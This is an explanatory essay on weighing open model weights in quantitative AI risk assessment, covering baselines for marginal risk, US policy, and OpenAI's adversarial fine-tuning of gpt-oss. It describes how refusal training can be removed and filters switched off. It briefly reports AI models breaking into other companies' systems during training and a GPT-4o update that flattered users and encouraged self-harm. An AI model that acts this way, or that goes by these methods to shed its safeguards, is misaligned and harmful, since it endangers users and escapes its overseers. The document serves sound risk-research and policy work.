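# How open model weights should count in quantitative AI risk assessment

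## What open weights change, and what a risk estimate contains

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, can be downloaded by anyone. Examples are Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service its developer controls. A quantitative risk assessment estimates in figures how much harm a model might do. Openness complicates the assessment because it raises some of those figures and lowers others.

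Companies disagree about open weights. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter in support of open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI soon joined them, although both offer mostly closed models, but Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Specialists also disagree about how to estimate the risks of AI models. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what those methods are.

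### Weights, and what a download permits

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. During training, software feeds the network many examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to make the mistakes smaller. The result is a file of numbers, roughly 120 billion of them for gpt-oss-120b, and a much smaller program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the file gets the product of that spending for free, but still has to pay for the computers that run it.

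Models are trained in stages. Pre-training on text from across the internet gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights by the same procedure, but it uses a smaller and more selective set of examples and needs far less computing power. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a minority language.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or asks people to rate its answers and rewards the kind they approve of. Many developers also train the model to resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts that attackers have devised to get around refusals. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so downloaded copies have it too. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again, which can undo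 the refusal training. Researchers call such changes "tampering" when they are made after release. Malicious fine-tuning is tampering that aims to remove refusals or strengthen harmful abilities.

Filters around a model are separate programs that don't change its weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. One classifier checks every request and blocks the harmful ones. Another checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Both keep a log. The developer suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and reports serious cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under another name. The developer also pays people who report new jailbreaks, and updates the model and the classifiers every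 24 hours to resist them.

All of that depends on the developer running the model. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable them. An attacker has to do at least some work to remove refusal training, but can simply leave a filter off.

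People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama is restrictive enough that the model is not usually considered open source. The missing data matter much less to an estimate of misuse risk than to a researcher tracing the source of a model's biases, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model. Licence conditions also matter little to the estimate, because a criminal will ignore them.

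Access through a service also comes in degrees. Some developers offer only a chat window. Others let customers' software send requests to the model, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines and under the developer's rules. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call their division into open and closed "reductive, but useful". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also acknowledges that the division is reductive, but explains that the line still belongs at the public download because, after that point, the developer can no longer update the filters, cut off a user, watch for abuse or shut the whole system down. A developer can also open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be equally free of the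 developer's controls, even though the developer never decided to release the weights.

### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: more people can access them, users can customise them more, users can run them locally, developers cannot recall them, and developers cannot monitor their use. Each property has a qualification that an assessor should take into account.

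Broader access means that users don't need anyone's approval. Developers sometimes restrict who may download a model, but such limits are hard to enforce. Meta limited access to its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked in March 2023. The main remaining barriers are skill and computing power. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models take so much hardware to run and fine-tune.

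Customisation includes fine-tuning a model, compressing its weights to fit a cheaper machine, and pruning some of them. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, so the difference between open and closed models here is one of degree, but closed developers decide which methods to allow.

Local use means running the model on one's own hardware, so the data stay on site. This benefits hospitals and banks with confidential records, but also anyone planning a crime.

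Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show that a developer cannot recall open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but other copies survive and people can share them. A developer can also release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

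By default, monitoring fails for an open model because the developer does not see what people ask it to do. But many users rent computing power, and a company that specialises in hosting particular models knows which ones it is running and could watch for abuse on the developer's behalf. When someone runs the model on a private machine, there is no hosting company to do this.

### The basic formula

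None of these properties is a harm or a benefit in itself. In a quantitative assessment a property counts only if it changes some number, and for deliberate misuse the numbers fit into one formula:

*Expected harm per year = the sum, over kinds of actor, of (attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success)*

Breaking risk into factors predates the current debate about AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a well-developed precedent from cybersecurity, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which divides risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to AI. For misuse, it splits the number of attempts into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, because a model might draw in new attackers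 or only speed up existing ones. Its companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), expresses risk as expected economic damage per year. For biological weapons, deaths may be the better unit.

An example with invented figures shows how the terms interact. Suppose that novices attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that each success causes $2 million in losses. Skilled groups make 10 attempts a year, with a 20% chance of success and a loss of $5 million per success. The expected harm is $12 million a year, with $2 million from novices and $10 million from skilled groups. Now suppose that a release doubles the novices' attempts and raises their chance of success to 0.5%, while the skilled groups' chance rises only to 22%. Expected harm from novices grows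 tenfold, to $20 million, because the doubling and the fivefold rise multiply. Expected harm from skilled groups rises to $11 million, which brings the total to $31 million. Errors also multiply, so an assessor who is off by a factor of three on two of the terms can be off by a factor of nine on the answer.

The example also shows why the sum runs over kinds of actor. Before the release, the average chance of success over all 1,010 attempts is about 0.3%, and the average loss at stake is about $2 million. Multiplying those averages by the number of attempts gives roughly $6 million, which is half the right answer because the actors who succeed most often also do the most damage.

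"Expected" here means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A guaranteed loss of $10 million a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected value. Most people would treat them differently, so an assessment needs to report the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average.

Openness touches every part of the formula:

- **Kinds of actor:** people whom a service would refuse or ban can use the model.
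- **Attempts:** no one can close an attacker's account, though the cost of hardware still limits use of the largest models.
- **Chance of success:** attackers can strip out refusals and train the model for their purpose, while defenders can use the same model to block them.
- **Loss per success:** attackers can adapt the model to reach bigger targets, and defenders can use it to limit the damage.

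Open weights cannot be recalled, so the harm can go on for as long as copies of the model remain useful. A formula for a single year leaves out the harm in later years.

### Which way openness pushes each kind of risk

The formula fits misuse best. It can also handle accidents if it counts ordinary uses of the model instead of attempts, and failures instead of successes. It fits loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them, rather poorly. Murray and colleagues start from a baseline of harm without AI, and they note that loss of control has no such baseline. Concentration of power is even harder to express as a yearly number of events with a monetary value. For all four risks, one can still ask whether open weights raise or lower them.

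| Type of risk | Effect of openness | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Up | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can neither watch them nor cut them off |
| Accidents | Both ways | Fine-tuning can damage safeguards unnoticed, and repairs may not reach every copy; but more outsiders can look for faults |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Outside safety research gains, but no one can correct or withdraw every copy |
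| Concentration of power | Mostly down | More people can run, adapt and build on advanced models without a developer's permission |

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that harmless-looking changes to a model can make it misbehave in ways that standard tests miss, and nobody disputes that more outsiders can look for such faults in an open model. Researchers disagree, though the entry for accidents does not show it, about failures that many products share. Kapoor and colleagues expect openness to reduce these failures, because users customise open models and so end up with more varied ones. Tse and colleagues worry that a large share of all applications will be built on a few open models, so that one flaw spreads to all of them. Both could be right, depending on how much users alter the models they download.

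Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, thinks that open models currently reduce the risk by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects open models to increase the risk once they can greatly speed up AI research or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) says that no one can permanently align a model that anyone can retrain, but it rates the threat of an AI takeover from open models as limited because closed models are about six months ahead and would give some warning. This reasoning holds only if the closed models are themselves under control.

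Power is the least contentious entry in the table. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the distribution of power among the benefits of open weights and warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate it. The entry is qualified with "mostly" because openness does little to reduce the power of the firms that supply chips and compute. Kapoor and colleagues expect that market to stay highly concentrated.

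Directions alone cannot settle whether a release does more harm than good, because a large effect one way can outweigh several small ones the other way. Getting from directions to sizes takes eight steps:

1. Choose the baseline, the state of the world with which to compare the release. The difference in expected harm between the two is the marginal risk.
2. Measure what the model can do after someone has modified it.
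3. Decide how much credit the safeguards deserve.
4. Estimate the harm from misuse, for each kind of actor.
5. Account for time, given that no one can undo the release.
6. Estimate the gains from outside testing, research and defence.
7. Combine the results, including those that move in opposite directions.
8. Decide on release, and check the estimate afterwards against what happens.

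## Choosing what to compare the release with

In the invented example above, the release raised expected harm from $12 million to $31 million a year. Its marginal risk is the difference, $19 million a year. "Marginal" here means additional, not small. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

The subtraction is easy, but the assessor has to judge which world the $12 million should describe, such as one without AI or one in which the developer kept the same model behind a service. That choice can determine whether the release looks dangerous or harmless.

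### Six steps, applied to one kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a procedure for assessing marginal risk from threat modelling in computer security. One of the two cases they worked through is the making of fake sexual images of real people without their consent. It shows what each of the six steps asks for:

1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor names the misuse, the people who would attempt it and their resources. Here they are individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know and of public figures.
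2. **Describe the existing risk, without open models.** People used Photoshop for this long before modern AI. Later, users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler machine-learning techniques.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across them. Controlling the software is much harder, because it runs on ordinary computers and has already spread widely.
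4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person. Once someone shares the tuned model, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Developers of closed image models can enforce restrictions that users of open ones easily get around, and several real incidents have involved open models.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** Some image models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop their spread. Platforms and police can act against people who distribute models tuned for this purpose. Laws against making the images may achieve less where people share them through anonymous or encrypted channels.
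6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already out, and they may move to smaller platforms to do it.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here. They judged the marginal risk to be low in their other case, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools first, and no malicious user was known to have succeeded with an open model.

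The 2024 verdict on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. An assessor therefore cannot copy the 2024 verdict into a new assessment, although the admissions do not show that anyone has misused an open model in this way.

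To get a number from the six steps, the assessor has to put their results into the formula for expected harm. The second and third steps supply the baseline number of attempts, chances of success and losses, and the fourth supplies the changes the release makes to them. The fifth is easy to leave out, but an estimate without it attributes to the release harm that new defences would prevent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

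They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, against the steps and found six incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of child sexual abuse material. It measured the starting point, finding that less than 1% of the material on forums dedicated to sharing it was photorealistic and computer-generated. It also traced most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models.

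At the fourth step, four of the seven studies gave no evidence of marginal risk, and two gave only some. Hazell showed in 2023 that language models can write personalised scam emails, but did not analyse whether such emails get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser found the same year that models cut the cost of writing propaganda, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. Gopal and colleagues warned that open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses, without comparing the models with information already on the internet.

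Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. They also chose only one study for each type of misuse, and did not require it to compare open models with anything. Their scores show how thin this evidence was in early 2024, but do not justify setting marginal risk to zero.

### Why the US government neither restricted open weights nor ruled it out

The shortage of evidence also shaped US policy. In July 2024 NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, published a report on large open-weight models called for by a presidential order. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines. And future open models had to add to the risk from those already released, since restrictions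 are most effective on models that people do not yet have.

Requiring all three makes the test demanding. A model that adds $30 million a year in expected harm over search engines, but nothing over last year's open models, has no marginal risk by this definition. NTIA recognized that a developer might exploit this, and added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

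NTIA concluded that the evidence it had was not enough to justify restrictions on open model weights, or to rule them out for the future. Part of the problem was that researchers mostly study models that are already out. Their results help establish a baseline but cannot show in advance what the next release will add, so the evidence for a restriction may arrive only after the weights are public. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds of concern and then act if necessary. The chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggests watching the leading closed models for early warning, because open models are likely to show similar abilities within months or years.

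Two years later the government began to set up reviews of advanced models but left out American open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. On August 4 the White House showed the main AI companies its plan for testing them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the review as voluntary. According to Xinhua, it covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though open models might face review later if their abilities jump. The same month the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security, and *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-weight AI was not among them. The testing plan was still unpublished in mid-October,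 when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

No rationale for the exemption has been published, so one can only guess at the baseline behind it. Exempting open models would make sense if they trail the closed models under review, because tests of the closed models would then give warning of what open models might later do. That reasoning fails once an open model leads in some dangerous ability, which may be why the White House reportedly kept later review possible.

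### Four baselines

NTIA's three conditions correspond to three different baselines, and developers sometimes use a fourth. Each answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No such model | How much harm has this kind of AI added altogether? | Charges one release with what earlier models already made possible |
| The same model, kept closed | What does publishing the weights add? | Depends on how well the closed service's safeguards really work |
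| The best open model already available | What does this release add to what anyone can download today? | Rises with every release |
| What rivals will probably release soon | How much sooner does the harm arrive? | Rests on a forecast that the developer has an interest in believing |

Murray and colleagues estimate each term of the formula for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. This baseline has the great advantage that it does not change over time. But each year's crime statistics include more crime committed with AI, so assessors must either rely on older data or use their judgement to remove AI's contribution. A practical compromise is to fix the baseline at the technology of a past year, such as 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline, in contrast to a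 "post-AI" one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

A developer that will offer its model either way, and is deciding only whether to publish the weights, should compare the release with the same model kept closed, because only that baseline isolates the effect of openness. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version would be safe, because users jailbreak closed models too, and can sometimes fine-tune the safeguards away through the developer's own service. Some misuse is also hard to recognize. A request to find flaws in a piece of code may come from its owner or from an attacker, and the developer of a closed model often cannot tell which. Closing the model therefore protects less against this kind of misuse than against requests that are plainly criminal.

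To judge what withholding a release would achieve, an assessor would naturally compare it with the best open model already available. Zhang recounts that OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, testing it alongside open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Tse and colleagues would include closed models in the comparison and use the result to set how much scrutiny a release gets. A model that exceeds the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

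A model no better than the existing ones can still add risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weak, but their conditions apply equally to a new release. Misuse stays level only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable, and they think the third is unlikely to hold because models with different strengths can do more in combination. Accidents can also increase. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault does more harm whenever it reaches additional users, however many similar products exist.

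The most permissive baseline includes models that rivals have not yet released. Under Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer was "on track to imminently pass" one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. On this reasoning, releasing open weights only brings forward harm that was coming anyway, so an assessor should count only the harm done in the months before a rival's release. The number of months depends on the capability lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one. If no rival follows, the release keeps adding harm after those months, and the developer cannot take the weights back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if every company counts what it expects from its rivals, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to, which makes those expectations more likely to come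 true.

Developers have not settled on any one of these. Of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework mentioned open-weight models already available. Under Meta's, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. On a literal reading, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that some developers use human performance as their baseline. Two companies can therefore both report a "low marginal risk" while using different baselines.

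### When every release passes and the total still climbs

If the baseline moves with each release, every release can pass while the total expected harm keeps growing, and better measurement cannot fix this. Suppose a rule allows any open release that adds no more than $10 million a year in expected harm over the best open model available. If ten releases follow and each adds $6 million, all ten pass, and together they add $60 million a year.

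If the baseline stays fixed at the day before the first release, the first model adds $6 million and passes. The second would bring the total to $12 million, so it fails.

A percentage limit can allow even more harm, because the increases compound. If each release may raise expected harm by 10% over the one before, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 and twenty by about 6.7. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives a separate reason to state increases in absolute amounts. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

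Bengio and colleagues also warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a substantial total increase, even if the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

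The baseline can rise through one developer's carelessness as well as through many careful developers each adding a little risk. Williams and colleagues also describe a race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing ground. When competitors' models serve as the baseline, the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. Open weights make this worse, because a careless closed developer can bring the baseline back down by tightening its safeguards, while a careless open release stays in the baseline for as long as people have copies.

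OpenAI's April 2025 framework tried to guard against such a race. The company said it would lower its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed the other developer's lapse, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledged the change. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. These are real constraints, but the standard set by that last promise still drops if the other developer weakens its safeguards further.

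Defenders of marginal risk reply that absolute risk, the total expected harm with the release in place, has the opposite fault, because taken alone it counts harm that would happen anyway against a model. In the example, suppose that other companies have already made nine of the releases and that the tenth developer's model would add no harm. Harm is already $54 million above the fixed baseline, so the tenth model fails the test. Withholding it would leave harm unchanged and deprive the public of whatever good the model would have done. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its policy when it said that its own contribution would be small in such a case. NTIA looked at marginal risk for a related reason, to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

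The reply is sound if the tenth model merely substitutes for the other nine. Substitution is plausible for much misuse, because an attacker who already has a good enough tool gains little from another, but it describes loss of control poorly. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second could double that chance.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, makes a harsher version of the objection. It describes a virus laboratory so badly secured that it has a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic, and treats marginal risk as an excuse for running such a laboratory because others do too. The comparison works best for harms that add up, as accidents at separate laboratories do, and is weaker for harms where one model can substitute for another. Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes reason this way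 in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk of one more can seem fairly low, although those laboratories operate under strict regulation that AI developers do not face.

Marginal figures can also mislead when several actors could each cause the same harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, but some courts would still hold them all liable. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* suggested that the distortion is modest for AI because, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total.

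That arithmetic gives the wrong total when the risks overlap. Suppose three developers each have an independent 90% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.9%. Removing any one developer lowers that chance only to 99%, so each developer's marginal risk is 0.9 percentage points. An assessor who added up the three marginal risks would get 2.7 percentage points, although the total risk is 99.9%.

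Older industries have used moving baselines without this problem because they set the allowance differently. In European transport regulation, a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The new system is compared with the latest one, much as in the AI case, but the permitted increase in risk is zero. The ten releases in the example passed because the rule let each one be slightly more dangerous than the last.

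The strength of the defenders' reply depends on who is deciding. The tenth developer, acting alone, can change only the risk that its own release adds. A regulator with authority over all ten developers could have stopped the second release. It cannot argue that the harm was coming anyway, because the harm came through releases it approved. The regulator faces the tenth developer's problem only when releases come from countries outside its authority.

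### Which figures to report

Because developers and regulators need different numbers, an assessor should report both marginal and absolute risk, and should name and date every baseline. Suppose that the attacks in the example cost $100 million a year before the first of the ten releases. A useful report on the tenth would give three figures:

- Expected harm with the release in place is $160 million a year.
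- That is $6 million more than with the best open model available on the date of the assessment.
- It is $60 million more than on the fixed date before the first release.

The first figure shows the climb but not how much of the harm this model causes. A reader who saw only the second would approve the release without noticing the climb. If the developer could instead offer the same model as a closed service, the report needs a fourth figure comparing the release with that option.

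The report should specify the version of each model in the baseline and whether its safeguards were on or off, because "existing technology" is too vague. It should also separate known releases from forecasts of what rivals will do, so that a reader who doubts the forecasts can exclude them.

The absolute figure will usually be less certain than the marginal one. Williams and colleagues observe that total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, whereas comparisons between models can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are unknown. This uncertainty is a reason to give the absolute figure as a wide range, but an assessment should still include it, because the marginal figure does not show total risk.

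Someone also has to track the total risk as it accumulates. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative growth in capability has changed the right threshold for release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks them to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Fixed baseline dates will need updating as the old data become less useful. When an assessor moves the date forward, the report should carry over the harm accumulated since the old date, because otherwise the change resets the total to zero.

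## Measuring what the model can do after it is modified

An attack's chance of success depends on the model the attacker uses, and with open weights that may be a modified version of the one the developer published. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% as released, because it always refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. An assessor who relied on the first score would have concluded that the model couldn't help with such questions.

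### As-shipped and extractable capability

As-shipped capability is what a model shows in the form its developer released. Extractable capability is the most a determined user could get from the same weights, for instance by removing refusals, training on specialist material, connecting the model to a web browser or letting it try many times. Removing the safeguards uncovers abilities the model already had, and the safety gap is the resulting increase in the capability it shows. Further training can also add abilities, so extractable capability can be higher than the safety gap alone suggests.

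The developer of a closed model can reasonably test the system it runs, with refusals and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower score at release than a closed one, because users can later modify the open model to raise its score.

For open weights, a test of the released model gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone who tries harder may get more out of it. Testing a deliberately modified model gives a higher lower bound, closer to the truth. Tse and colleagues describe such tests as giving a tighter upper bound, but this claims too much, since a better attack on the safeguards or a better training run might succeed where the tested one failed. The assessor still has to judge how much further a real attacker could go.

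The answer also depends on who the attacker is. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user:

- Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own.

The formula should assign novices whatever capability the most skilled person willing to share has extracted, even if they could not extract it themselves. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, and an ordinary user can then download it.

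### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published on release day in August 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to measure extractable capability before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The assumed adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

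The researchers ran two kinds of test, both using reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted behaviour. In the first, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused nearly 0% of them, and its general ability stayed largely intact. In the second, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including questions about errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a program or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text.

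OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss specifically for this because they thought it was far from the threshold and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

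The researchers compared the tuned model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The table combines the results with the expert baselines and some scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

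| Test | Expert baseline, and how tuned gpt-oss did | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | About 20%; above | Behind | Level with all three |
| Hard-to-find laboratory knowledge | 63% or 80%; between the two | One point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54%; below | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
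| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%; below | Behind | Clearly ahead of all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | No single baseline | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | None measured | 3 points behind | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | None measured; 0% without hints | Level, at 0% | Not compared |

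In the model card, o3 scores highest on the test of laboratory knowledge, but Wallace and colleagues found the tuned model one point ahead. The results may differ because they tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the final one.

Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. An attacker might therefore get much of the gain without spending the full budget. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and the tuned one scored only slightly higher on the professional challenges, within the margin of error. Most failures came from trouble working independently, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, rather than from ignorance of hacking. This finding could go out of date quickly, since developers are working to fix those weaknesses for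 ordinary customers.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how far persistence alone would take an attacker. The hacking scores count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. To estimate the effect of more attempts, they fitted this curve:

*Percentage solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how often repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If attempts were independent, *α* would be 1, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt would solve about 46% of challenges within 12 attempts and 75% within about 27. When attempts tend to fail together, *α* is lower and each new attempt adds less. For tuned gpt-oss, the curve reached 75% of the professional challenges only after an estimated 367 attempts. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program might be able to make that many attempts, but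 an intruder on a live system would probably be noticed first.

### What the conclusion rests on

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. The argument is that tuned gpt-oss is generally no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below High. The table reasonably supports the first claim, but the second is harder to check because OpenAI has not published the rule that separates High from the level below.

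Whether the models "exceed experts" on the test of laboratory knowledge depends on which expert score the rule uses. Every model beat 63%, the score of a strong individual expert, but none beat 80%, the score experts reach when their most common answer counts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to High and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer had advised OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same signal. On TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for this study, o3 also scored below the experts, so the judgement that o3 is below High now depends on two tests of the same skill rather than one. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided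 to treat another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and they acknowledge that this understates the worst those models could do. They used jailbreak prompts to get around refusals, but mostly tested these models without the web browser that gpt-oss had.

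Comparing tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals probably makes its release look more dangerous than it was. If tuned gpt-oss scores 60 on a test and an untuned rival scores 57, the release seems to add three points. But if the same training would lift the rival to 65, the release adds nothing, because attackers could already have tuned the rival to score higher. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that most differences in setup favour their own model, so a rival that still beats it really is more capable.

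The argument works if the researchers brought out nearly all of gpt-oss's capabilities. "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" lists several reasons why they may not have. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have got better results by letting a model split a task among several copies of itself. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Both scores in the comparison are therefore lower bounds, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

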